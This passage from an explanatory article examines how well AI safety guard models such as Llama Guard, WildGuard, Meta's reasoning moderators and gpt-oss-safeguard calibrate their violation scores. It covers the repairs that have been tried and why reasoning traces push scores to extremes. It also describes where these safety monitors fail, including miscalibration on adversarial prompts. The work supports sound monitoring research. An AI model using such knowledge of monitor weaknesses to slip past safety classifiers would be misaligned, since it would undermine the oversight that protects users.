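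Six of the nine models can classify both user prompts and AI responses. They are three generations of Meta's Llama Guard, the "defensive" and "permissive" versions of Nvidia's Aegis-Guard, and WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI. MD-Judge and two classifiers from the HarmBench project classify only responses. The study tested the models' built-in lists of harms, not policies written by an operator. It left out ShieldGemma because that model takes one policy per request, while the datasets' labels follow other policies.

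The team took each score from the logits of the model's two label tokens, such as "safe" and "unsafe", as Shieldstral's software does. They sorted the verdicts by confidence into 15 equal-width bins between 0 and 1 and computed the ECE. With two labels, the confidence can't fall below 50%, so only eight of the 15 bins can contain verdicts.

### Confident verdicts, mostly "safe"

On the prompts in WildGuardMix, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, but they were right less often than that. Models that write out their reasoning first can be even more extreme. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of one such model's scores were at 0 or 1. Among the nine models, WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on prompts, at 14.4%, though its ECE ranged from 4.4% on one dataset to 33.8% on another. MD-Judge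 had the lowest average on responses, at 11.4%. The highest averages were about 28% on both tasks.

Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in six of the nine models (the three Llama Guards, WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers), but not in MD-Judge or either Aegis-Guard. Both Aegis-Guards still had an average ECE of about 22% on prompts, because ECE counts a gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction.

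The Llama Guards' mistakes were mostly missed violations. WildGuardMix has 971 harmless and 754 harmful prompts, and the first Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of the harmless ones and missed 60.9% of the harmful ones. These rates mean that about 93% of the prompts it flagged were harmful, but so were about 33% of those it judged safe, so an operator could rely on its high violation scores far more than on its low ones.

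The averages also depend on two of the seven prompt datasets, SimpleSafetyTests and the HarmBench prompts, which contain no harmless items. On such a set, a model that flags everything with full confidence has an ECE of zero. WildGuard had a low ECE on both, at 4.4% and 6.3%. Without them, its average rises to 18.1%, and the permissive Aegis-Guard becomes the best-calibrated model on prompts, at 15.5%.

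### When the input changes

The twelfth dataset contains adversarial prompts, whose wording differs sharply from ordinary requests, and the responses to them. The ECE of the six models ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on the prompts, while the ECE of all nine models ranged from 12.1% to 30.8% on the responses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the prompts differed more from the training data than the responses did. Prompt length does not seem to be the cause, since the ECE of the Llama Guards was high for both short and long prompts.

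WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on the adversarial prompts but an ECE of 34.9%, so its probabilities were poor even though most of its verdicts were right. Overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE that high. An F1 of 92.8% implies that at most 13.4% of the verdicts were wrong, so even with 100% confidence in every verdict, the average confidence would exceed the accuracy by at most 13.4 points. If both figures describe the same verdicts, the other 21.5 points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. An operator would need to know this before choosing a repair, because making the scores less extreme would worsen the underconfidence.

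Calibration also varied with the model that had written the response. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on responses from Qwen and 37.3% on responses from Koala, and Llama Guard 2's ranged from 5.8% to 39.4% across models other than GPT-4. The team attributes this to some guard models having been trained on responses from a single model. That can explain only part of the variation, because WildGuard was trained on responses from many models and its ECE still varied widely. Each group had only 33 to 69 responses, so some of the variation is chance. All nine guard models had an ECE of zero on responses from GPT-4, because it had plainly refused the requests and its refusals were easy to classify.

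The variation also arises because some guard models partly judge the prompt when they should judge the response. Liu and colleagues paired 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts with a blank response. Llama Guard 3 gave the blank an average 63% probability of being safe after a harmless prompt, but only 16% after a harmful one. *Safety Reconstructed* reports a similar test from 2026 with 250 real, safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. The unsafe prompt raised the share of flagged responses by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 31 for WildGuard, but not at all for ShieldGemma, which has a separate template for judging responses. A score that depends on the prompt will match the observed violation rate only for some mixtures of prompts.

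### Three repairs

Liu and colleagues tried three ways to correct the scores without retraining the model. All three are easiest to describe using z, the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe".

**Temperature scaling** divides z by the fitted number T. With T = 2, a z of 4 becomes 2 and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest average cross-entropy on labelled examples.

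The team fitted one T per model on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and used it on all the other datasets. This helped only a little on prompts. For example, the first Llama Guard's ECE on WildGuardMix prompts fell from 28.6% to 26.0%. It fell to 19.9% when the team instead fitted T on just 100 labelled examples from WildGuardMix. For Llama Guard 3 on WildGuardMix responses, the T from XSTest raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while a T fitted on matching data lowered it to 8.6%.

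However, T alone can't correct a lopsided model. For the first Llama Guard on WildGuardMix, calibrated scores would average about 0.33 among the prompts it judged safe and 0.93 among those it flagged. If the model starts out equally confident in both kinds of verdict, a T that raises the first average to 0.33 also lowers the second to 0.67. The other two repairs would work better here because they move all the scores in the same direction.

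For **contextual calibration**, the software first sends the usual instructions with the content left blank and records the model's probabilities of "unsafe" and "safe". For each real item, it divides each probability by the blank's probability for the same answer, then rescales the two results to add up to 1. The blank then scores exactly 0.5. In terms of logits, the software subtracts the blank's z from the item's z.

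The correction can be large. Llama Guard 2 gave a blank prompt a 98.9% probability of being safe, which leaves 1.1% for "unsafe". For a post with a violation score of 0.05, dividing by these probabilities gives 0.05/0.011 = 4.55 for "unsafe" and 0.95/0.989 = 0.96 for "safe", so the new score is 4.55/5.51, or 0.83. Any post that originally scored above 0.011 now scores above 0.5. The correction lowers scores from the defensive Aegis-Guard, which gave the blank prompt only a 29.4% probability of being safe. A post now needs an original score above 0.706 to be flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

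This repair assumes that an unbiased model would rate empty content as equally likely to violate the policy or comply with it. That is questionable for moderation, since a blank message breaks no rule and should get a low violation score.

**Batch calibration** replaces the blank with a batch of real, unlabelled content. The software computes the batch's average violation score, b, and subtracts ln(b/(1 − b)) from every z. An item with the average score then gets 0.5. If b is 0.10, a post with a score of 0.20 rises to 0.69. This makes sense if about half of the batch breaks the rule. On a platform where 1% of posts are violations, a well-calibrated model would have b = 0.01, and the adjustment would turn a correct score of 0.01 into 0.5.

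| Repair | New value of z | Data needed | Can it change a decision at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | z / T | labelled examples | no |
| Contextual calibration | z − z of the blank | one blank input | yes |
| Batch calibration | z − ln(b/(1 − b)) | unlabelled content | yes |

None of the three calibration methods changes the order of the scores under a fixed policy, so PRAUC stays the same. An operator who applies contextual or batch calibration and leaves the threshold at 0.5 in effect chooses a new threshold for the old scores.

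The next table gives the average ECE, in percent, before and after each repair. The first number in each cell is for prompts and the second is for responses.

| Model | No repair | Temperature | Contextual | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 / 22.7 | 26.3 / 19.4 | 25.8 / 19.1 | 29.1 / 20.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 / 23.2 | 22.2 / 20.5 | 20.0 / 30.2 | 24.1 / 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 / 24.0 | 16.1 / 22.0 | 15.4 / 30.6 | 21.3 / 23.7 |
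| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 / 26.1 | 22.8 / 24.2 | 21.7 / 19.0 | 29.5 / 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 / 19.4 | 21.7 / 18.9 | 21.8 / 20.0 | 28.7 / 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 / 18.8 | 14.0 / 18.3 | 24.1 / 20.8 | 21.3 / 18.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – / 28.0 | – / 26.2 | – / 38.4 | – / 27.6 |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – / 17.8 | – / 14.6 | – / 26.5 | – / 19.0 |
| MD-Judge | – / 11.4 | – / 14.5 | – / 33.3 | – / 14.6 |

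Liu and colleagues conclude that contextual calibration works better for prompts and temperature scaling for responses. Their results support the claim about responses well. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine models. The exception was MD-Judge, which had not been overconfident.

Contextual calibration lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six models, but much of the gain came from the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts. If a model leans towards "safe", contextual calibration raises all its violation scores, and a higher score is always better on those two datasets. WildGuard's ECE fell to 0.2% and 0.1% on them, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on the OpenAI Moderation dataset, which is mostly harmless. On the five datasets that contain both harmful and harmless prompts, contextual calibration lowered the average for only two of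 the six models, the first Llama Guard and the defensive Aegis-Guard.

Temperature scaling worked much better on the six general-purpose language models in *Safety-Flag*. With T between 2.7 and 9.0, their ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. For Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 36.8% to 11.8%. The models started out extremely overconfident, so there was more to correct, and *Safety-Flag* fitted T on half of its items and tested it on the other half. An operator who fits T on labels from one forum and applies it to another shouldn't expect gains this large.

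### What ECE can miss

A measured ECE depends partly on the number of items in each bin. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten verdicts with a confidence of 0.8. On average eight are right, but chance produces a typical gap of about 10 percentage points between accuracy and confidence. With 1,000 verdicts, the typical gap is about one point. ECE adds up the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction, so these chance errors don't cancel. A small dataset can therefore make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated, which is a particular problem for the groups of 33 to 69 responses above.

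Bin placement matters less with more data. *Safety-Flag* pooled about 1,400 items and computed ECE twice, once with bins of equal width and once with bins holding equal numbers of items. The two results never differed by more than 0.3 percentage points. Some measures avoid fixed bins. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes Cutoff Calibration Error, which checks calibration over whole ranges of scores, such as everything above a threshold, and so comes close to what an operator needs to know.

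Rare violations cause a different problem, because ECE weights each bin by its size. Imagine 10,000 posts, of which 200 have a violation score of 0.9. Only 80 of those 200 are violations, so the actual rate is 40%. If the scores of the other 9,800 posts are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. That looks excellent, although most of the posts the model would block are permitted. An operator should compute the calibration error separately for posts near or above the threshold.

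Splitting the results by true label can also show errors that are hard to see in the average. In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B had one of the two lowest overall ECEs of the six general-purpose models, 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful items. Its calibration error was 31.0% on harmful items and 6.3% on harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, with 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything. These split figures help locate errors but don't test calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model has a gap within each group, because 100% of the harmful items it scores at 0.8 are harmful, rather than 80%.

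Disagreement about the policy is the hardest limit to remove. ECE counts every difference between the verdict and the dataset's label as an error, even if the model correctly applied its own rules. ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items in *Safety-Flag*, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Its ECE of 17.8% therefore reflects both bad probabilities and content that its policy never prohibited. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the permissive version of Aegis-Guard had a lower ECE than the defensive version on the OpenAI Moderation dataset (15.7% against 30.2%) but a higher one on WildGuardMix prompts (12.6% against 8.0%), probably because the strictness of each version suited a different set of labels.

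The labels may be unreliable. *Safety-Flag* had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six datasets. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On Aegis, kappa was 0.91 between the two models but only 0.68 and 0.61 between each model and the published labels. On the other five datasets, agreement with the labels was at least 0.84. The sample is small, but it suggests that some of the high calibration errors on Aegis, such as 33.4% for Llama Guard 3, come from the labels.

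### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Later studies confirm that guard models are often miscalibrated, but differ on how badly. *Safety Reconstructed* reports the largest set of new figures and covers several models that Liu and colleagues could not test in 2024. Its own model, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest average ECE, 8.75%. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the content and measures how well it can reconstruct them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe", instead of predicting a verdict token. It uses the difference between the two results as z. Among the conventional models, Llama Guard 3 averaged 9.5%, WildGuard 10.9% and the largest Qwen3Guard 13.8%.

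Two of these models were also in the 2024 study, and the results for the same datasets are far apart:

| Model and dataset | ECE in Liu and colleagues | ECE in *Safety Reconstructed* |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, ToxicChat | 19.8% | 8.0% |
| WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation | 33.8% | 20.6% |
| WildGuard, BeaverTails | 23.2% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, ToxicChat | 14.5% | 7.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, OpenAI Moderation | 13.9% | 7.1% |
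| Llama Guard 3, BeaverTails | 32.3% | 26.6% |

The models have not changed, so the gaps must come from the samples, the instructions or the calculation. Comparing ECEs from different papers is therefore unreliable.

The gap is even larger for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on the OpenAI Moderation dataset. *Safety Reconstructed* reports an ECE of 28.8%, about six times the 4.5% that Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *UniGuard*. The policy is probably the cause again. Qwen3Guard has a middle label, "controversial", for borderline content, and *Safety Reconstructed* used the strict mode, which counts that label as unsafe. Pham and colleagues probably treated it differently, since their F1 for the model is also higher, 78.8% against 66.1%.

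*Safety Reconstructed* also reports cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes much more than ECE does. Llama Guard 4 and the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian have similar average ECEs (12.7% and 11.8%) but very different average cross-entropies (1.69 and 0.35). Llama Guard 4's cross-entropy is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every item an uninformative score of 0.5, because it assigned near-total confidence to some wrong verdicts.

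Training can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) trained guard models to judge paraphrases of the same text consistently, which cut the ECE of Llama Guard models on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%. Granite Guardian models were already fairly well calibrated on that dataset and stayed so. But in *Safety Reconstructed*, the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian had an ECE of 17.6% on BeaverTails and 65.4% on harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

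Pham and colleagues tested six public guard models on three kinds of input that many guard models never saw in training. One benchmark contains records of AI agents using tools, another pairs such records with a written policy, and the third pairs conversations with policies that vary by example. Every model had an ECE above 30% on at least one of the three. The smallest Qwen3Guard had an ECE between 2% and 9% on ordinary prompts and responses, but about 40% on both benchmarks with policies. PolicyGuard-4B, a model trained to detect policy violations, had 15.2% and 8.2% on those two benchmarks and 45.0% on the agent records without a policy. Good calibration on ordinary prompts therefore gives an operator little assurance that scores will be well calibrated under a custom policy.

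Pham and colleagues then trained a version of Qwen3Guard to be consistent across formats. They took 1,000 safety cases and rewrote each as a conversation and as records of one or several agents, alongside the original prompt or response. During training, they compared the model's confidence in one version of a case with the average probability it gave the correct label in the others. The penalty for too much confidence was twice the penalty for too little. The resulting model had an average ECE of 7.9% on the three new benchmarks, compared with 30.0% without the calibration penalty, 18.5% with temperature scaling and 15.3% with contextual calibration. These figures aren't entirely comparable, because the version without the penalty and the one with temperature scaling probably come from different training runs. Their F1 differs by two points on one benchmark, which temperature scaling can't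 cause because it only divides the logits.

They also tested how well a threshold works when the input changes. On development data, they chose a minimum confidence so that the model would decide at least 80% of cases itself and pass the rest to a person. On the new benchmarks, the model without the calibration penalty decided only 34% to 42% of cases, so about three in five would have gone to a reviewer instead of the planned one in five at most. The calibrated model decided 73% to 78%, but its F1 on the cases decided automatically was lower on the agent records, at 75.0% compared with 87.5%.

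Lowering calibration error doesn't control how many permitted posts a system blocks. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that neither temperature scaling nor isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from scores to observed frequencies, guarantees a particular false positive rate at a given threshold. Both methods also work poorly when a model produces only a few distinct scores, because they can't separate posts that have the same score.

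## Meta's moderation models: scores after written reasoning

The nine guard models in the 2024 calibration study gave their verdicts immediately. A reasoning model first writes out an analysis of the case, called a reasoning trace, and this changes what the probability of the verdict token measures. Liu and colleagues at Meta, a different team from the one behind the calibration study, encountered this problem while training moderation classifiers on three tasks built from production data. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In March 2026, Meta was testing moderation tools built on large language models and planned to cut back its use of outside moderation firms, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

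The prompt in the Meta study contains a post, details of the account that published it and a policy written as a series of steps. The model returns a reasoning trace r, a label ŷ and a probability p̂. The label is the word "true" or "false" in the last field of a short structured record, and p̂ comes from the probability the model assigns to that word.

### Why the scores gather near 0 and 1

Suppose the trace ends by concluding that the account impersonates a bank and therefore breaks the policy. The model then only has to copy that conclusion into the last field, so "true" gets a probability close to 1 even if the case was doubtful. The operator wants P(y = 1 | q), the probability of a violation given the prompt q, which holds the policy and the content. The software instead reads P(y = 1 | r, q), which also depends on one particular trace r. The Meta team found that these scores peaked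 near 0 and near 1.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues tracked this within a reasoning trace in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study from Apple. They cut the trace off after each token and read the probability of "unsafe" at that point. For one harmless prompt, it rose from 9% to 99% as the model wrote. The average over all wrongly flagged items also rose steadily towards 100%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) had reported similar sharpening in models that grade text, and found that removing the reasoning often improved the grades.

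Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on calibration in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. They trained each of three Qwen3 models twice on 500 examples from the OpenAI Moderation dataset, once with the reinforcement learning algorithm that Meta used and once with supervised training on the correct label. They tested the models on the rest of that dataset and on XSTest. The error rates below are 100% minus the published accuracy, and all figures are percentages.

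| Model and test set | Error rate, reinforcement learning | ECE, reinforcement learning | ECE, supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, OpenAI Moderation | 12.2 | 12.2 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, OpenAI Moderation | 11.0 | 11.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, OpenAI Moderation | 11.2 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, XSTest | 20.2 | 20.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, XSTest | 12.2 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, XSTest | 13.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |

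After reinforcement learning, the ECE is almost exactly the error rate. A model that was 100% confident in every verdict would show the same pattern, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy would be its error rate. The last column doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the supervised models answered without writing out their reasoning first.

Two peaks in the scores, near 0 and 1, are a problem when wrong verdicts get the same extreme scores as right ones. A classifier that was always right could give every violation a 1 and every permitted post a 0, and it would be perfectly calibrated. But suppose 1,000 posts score above 0.99, 800 of them are violations, and the order within the group is random. Then no threshold inside the group raises precision much above 80%.

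*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) also argues that temperature scaling, or any other rescaling that preserves the order of the scores, cannot restore recall at a fixed false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, Na's reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items and a small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8%, but the two models also differ in design. The Apple comparison is cleaner because both versions were fine-tuned Llama models with 8 billion parameters. Recall was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without it, although reasoning gave higher accuracy at the default threshold.

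An operator that blocks automatically may need an even stricter setting. If 1% of posts break the rule, catching 60% of them at 90% precision requires a false positive rate of about 0.07% or lower.

### Averaging over several traces

The first repair follows from the law of total probability. A model can write many different traces for the same post, and each has some probability P(r | q). The score the operator wants is the average of the scores after each trace, weighted by how likely the model is to write it:

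$$P(y=1 \mid q) = \sum_r P(r \mid q)\,P(y=1 \mid r, q) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(y=1 \mid r_i, q)$$

Nobody can list every possible trace, so the software samples N of them and averages their scores. Likely traces appear more often in the sample, so the average needs no explicit weights.

Suppose four traces for one post give scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97. Their average is 0.74. Any one of these scores alone would have looked nearly certain, and the third would have been in the wrong direction. The formula requires the software to average the probabilities. Averaging the four logits and converting the result back to a probability would give 0.88.

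Because each trace gives a score near 0 or 1, the average is roughly the share of traces that ended in "violation". With four traces, it falls near 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which is a coarse scale for setting a threshold. The average is also noisy. If 80% of all possible traces for a post would end in "violation", the typical error of the average is about 20 percentage points with four traces and 5 with 64. All four traces would agree 41% of the time, giving a score near 0 or 1.

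In the Meta study, this method raised R@P90 by 0.03 to 0.05, with little further gain beyond about four samples. A single sampled trace already gave a gain of 0.03, so averaging added at most 0.02. The rest probably came from the change in how the model sampled its text. The best sampling temperatures were between 0.7 and 1.0. (This temperature controls how varied the text is, and is separate from the T fitted in temperature scaling.) Above 1.0, the model more often produced output that the software couldn't parse.

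The gain is small partly because traces for the same post usually agree. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that two independently sampled traces led to different verdicts for only 2.5% of text items and 7.8% of images. If verdicts on every contested text item split 80 to 20, two traces would disagree on such an item 32% of the time, and the 2.5% rate would mean that about 8% of text items were contested. For the rest, averaging gives the same extreme score as a single trace. Na found that a majority vote over new traces changed 5.1% of verdicts. The model's internal state already showed signs of the verdict near the start of the trace, which suggests that much of the text justified a decision already made.

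Reinforcement learning reduces the disagreement further. Before reinforcement learning on one of Meta's tasks, the share of posts for which at least half of the sampled answers were correct rose from 0.72 with one sample to 0.77 with 32. Afterwards, it rose only from 0.82 to 0.83. The trained model was more accurate, but averaging helped it less because its traces differed less.

The formula also describes only the model's own distribution of traces. If the model misreads a policy the same way every time, the average may be 0.99 for a permitted post, so whether the average matches the observed violation rate needs testing. The best evidence that it does comes from another field, questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found that reasoning worsened the calibration of the answer's probability in most settings, but improved the calibration of agreement among sampled answers in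 all 16 comparisons.

The computation required grows in proportion to the number of traces. The reasoning guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* generated about 238 tokens per verdict and took about 10 seconds on one graphics card, while a guard without reasoning took 68 milliseconds. Four traces would need about 950 tokens. A server can generate them in parallel to limit the delay, but it still has to generate four times as many tokens. That extra computation is hard to justify on every post for a gain of 0.02 or less.

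### A second decision after sub-questions

The second repair, which Liu and colleagues call reflection, needs only one reasoning trace. After its reasoning, the model fills in a longer record with a first decision, answers to true-or-false sub-questions such as whether the post contains a web address, and then a final decision.

On the third task, PRAUC rose from 0.77 without reflection to 0.89 with it, and R@P90 rose from 0.05 to 0.59. At 90% precision, a system would catch 590 of every 1,000 violations with reflection, compared with 50 without it. The low R@P90 without reflection is consistent with the two-peaked scores, since R@P90 depends heavily on the highest-scoring posts.

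The improved score almost certainly comes from the last decision. The Meta team does not state this explicitly, but the caption of its score histograms contrasts "last- vs. first-decision scoring", and the histogram with reflection is less extreme. An operator copying the method should read the probability of the word in the last field, since the first field comes straight after the trace and mostly repeats its conclusion.

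It is less clear why the last decision should be any better, because the model's context by then already contains the trace's conclusion and the first decision. The sub-questions may be the reason. If a first decision of "true" is followed by two answers that point the other way, the model can't reach the last decision just by copying earlier text, and the probability can fall. The published results don't test this explanation, but an experiment that kept both decisions and removed the sub-questions would.

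The result also comes from a single task, and R@P90 changed a lot in this study for other reasons. On the first task, it rose from 0.18 to 0.85 when the team increased the samples used for each training update from 128 to 2,048. Even so, a rise from 0.05 to 0.59 for the same model is far larger than any gain from averaging, and the extra fields add only a few tokens.

The Meta team also describes the scores after reflection as more calibrated. PRAUC and R@P90 can't support that claim because they depend only on the order of the scores. The team's evidence is histograms with fewer scores at the extremes. A histogram shows how many posts received each score, but not how many of those posts were violations. If 200 posts move from 0.99 to 0.70 and 198 of them are violations, the scores are less extreme but the calibration is worse. The study reports neither ECE nor a plot of scores against observed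 violation rates, so it shows that ranking improved but not whether calibration did.

### What the training rewards

Meta used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each a reward. It then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. For example, if a correct label earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and six of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training makes the text of the correct answers more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

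The size of p̂ plays no part in this reward. Consider a group of posts that the model cannot tell apart, of which a share v are violations, and let s be the probability that the model answers "violation". The expected reward is

$$v s + (1-v)(1-s) = (1-v) + (2v-1)\,s$$

This is a straight line in s, so the best value of s is always 0 or 1. With v = 0.8, answering "violation" every time earns 0.80 on average, while answering it 80% of the time earns 0.68. The cross-entropy loss used in supervised training is instead lowest at s = v. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on a model for multiple-choice decisions, says that a reward of 1 or 0 "trains the answer, not the probability". The same argument applies to the traces as a group, which may be why they agree more after training.

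Ranking can also get worse. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that during GRPO training, accuracy on test questions kept rising while the model's confidence steadily became less able to separate right answers from wrong ones.

At Meta, rewarding only the correct label also shortened the explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, until the model was writing little more than the label. The team therefore combined four equally weighted rewards, for the correct label, the required format, a target length and the quality of the reasoning. They scored the reasoning against a rubric, for example on whether it had compared two profile pictures correctly, using a language model or human annotations.

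On the first task, adding the length reward left the F1 of Qwen3-8B at 0.49, and adding the rubric raised it to 0.61. The confidence intervals for 0.49 and 0.61 overlap, but a second model showed a similar total gain, from 0.47 to 0.60. On the third task, the rubric raised PRAUC by 4%. The four rewards improve the verdicts and explanations, but none of them depends on whether p̂ is accurate. *BLM-Guard* (2026) and *RAVEN++* (2025), both about moderating advertising, also reward correct labels and good reasoning.

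Reinforcement learning appeals to Meta mainly because it needs few labels. New expert reviewers take about two months to train and then produce a few hundred labels a week. With a few hundred examples, reinforcement learning often matched or beat supervised training on tens of thousands. The team could shrink the set further by keeping only examples on which six sampled answers disagreed. On the first task, 61 such examples gave a PRAUC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for all 677.

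Some of the labels that training did not require are still needed to check the scores, because 61 examples are far too few to show whether about 80% of items scored 0.8 violate the policy.

### Keeping doubt in the score

One way to deal with the problem is to include the probability in the training objective. Yaldiz and colleagues first sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models, looking for traces that already ended in a well-calibrated probability. They concluded that there were none for reinforcement learning to favour, because the decision token only extracts a decision already made in the trace. They then changed the training to adjust the decision token's probability directly, which lowered ECE by up to 9 percentage points and kept accuracy about the same.

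*SanSi* subtracts the model's stated probability from the reward, so a confident wrong answer earns a lower reward than a hesitant one. On average, this trains the model on the Brier score, which is best when the stated probability equals the true one. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) keeps the reward for correct answers unchanged and trains a separate pair of tokens to report confidence, with good results in mathematics and programming. A moderation team could do the same, although nobody has shown that it works for policy violations.

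Operators who can't retrain a model can take the score from somewhere other than its final answer probabilities. On some datasets, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reads reasoning models' answer probabilities 95% of the way through the trace, because the final ones can be too extreme to use. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) fits a small linear model that estimates confidence from a reasoning judge's internal activations, without sampling several traces.

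The score before any reasoning is also useful. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before the trace estimates whether the model is likely to get this kind of case right, while confidence after it estimates whether this particular answer is right. Chegini and colleagues averaged the two scores with equal weight when checking whether answers were supported by their sources. On one dataset, recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. They also found a partial remedy for safety classification that takes less compute. Telling one reasoning model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5% to 40.1% at the same false positive rate.

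Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, use the first score to decide whether to reason at all. Their model reads the probabilities of the possible answers immediately and stops if the highest is at least 0.9. Otherwise it writes a trace, reads the probabilities again and combines the two:

$$p = 0.25\,p_{\text{before}} + 0.75\,p_{\text{after}}$$

In one of their cases, a policy sends data requests under a legal hold to a human reviewer but exempts very small exports. The request covers eight records, so the exemption applies. The model initially gave 0.57 to "escalate" and 0.41 to the correct answer, "approve", but corrected the mistake after reasoning. If the reasoning had raised "approve" to 0.99, its combined score would have been 0.84.

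On 7,800 such cases, the largest model answered 39% without reasoning, and 96% of those answers were correct. On the rest, reasoning raised accuracy from 57% to 93%. That is a far bigger benefit than Na found on standard moderation datasets, where the same small Llama model had an F1 of 81.35% when trained with reasoning and 81.42% when trained without it. The policies explain much of the difference. In most moderation datasets, the task is to judge whether a text is harmful, while these cases require the model to apply numbered rules and exceptions in order. Na expected reasoning to help with multi-step policies like these, and Meta's prompts are more like them because they have separate policy steps.

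The combined score can still be too coarse for a strict threshold. When the model is nearly certain after reasoning, its chosen answer always scores between 0.75 and 0.975, depending only on the score before reasoning. An operator can still rank posts within that range, which is impossible when they all score 0.99. But because the weights of 0.25 and 0.75 are fixed settings, the operator would have to check the combined score against labelled posts before treating it as a probability.

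## gpt-oss-safeguard and prompted models: verdicts and self-reported scores

Meta's moderation models write out their reasoning, then return a label and a probability. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also reasons first, but it returns a verdict without a probability. OpenAI released it in October 2025 in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, which anyone may download, modify and run. Both are fine-tuned from gpt-oss, OpenAI's open general-purpose reasoning models.

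### What goes in and what comes out

The operator puts the policy in the system message and the content to be judged in the user message. The model writes its reasoning and its answer in separate parts of the output. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives several formats for the answer. The shortest is a single character, 1 for a violation and 0 for permitted content. The longest is a record with the verdict, the numbers of the violated rules, a brief rationale and a confidence field, which reads "high" in the example. OpenAI doesn't define "high" or report how often verdicts marked "high" are right.

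OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this design with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and must infer it from thousands of labelled examples, so a new rule requires retraining. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a policy on posts about cheating and use it without collecting labels first. OpenAI recommends the model for new or changing harms, for subtle cases, and for work where a good explanation matters more than speed. In March 2026 OpenAI added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers, described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

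OpenAI also states in the announcement that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still perform better than gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks, and that reasoning takes too much time and computation to run on all of a platform's content. OpenAI's internal version, Safety Reasoner, has used up to 16% of total computing power in some product launches. OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant content to the reasoning model. Those classifiers need a cutoff, so a threshold still determines which content the reasoning model judges.

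Applying several policies in one prompt is harder than applying one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracies of 46.3% for the 120b model and 43.6% for the 20b model on a test that counts an item as correct only if the verdict is right under every policy supplied. The plain gpt-oss models reached about 32%. Because the scoring is so strict, these figures imply much higher accuracy on each policy. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, for example, 46.3% would correspond to about 93% on each.

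### Why Mozilla's wrapper leaves the score empty

Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail, the wrapper that computes ShieldGemma's score from two logits, gives different guard models a common output format with a verdict, an explanation and a score. For gpt-oss-safeguard, it prompts the model to end its output with VIOLATION or SAFE. It leaves the score field empty because, according to the documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, the output is "a discrete verdict, not a calibrated probability". If the wrapper finds neither word, it treats the content as a violation.

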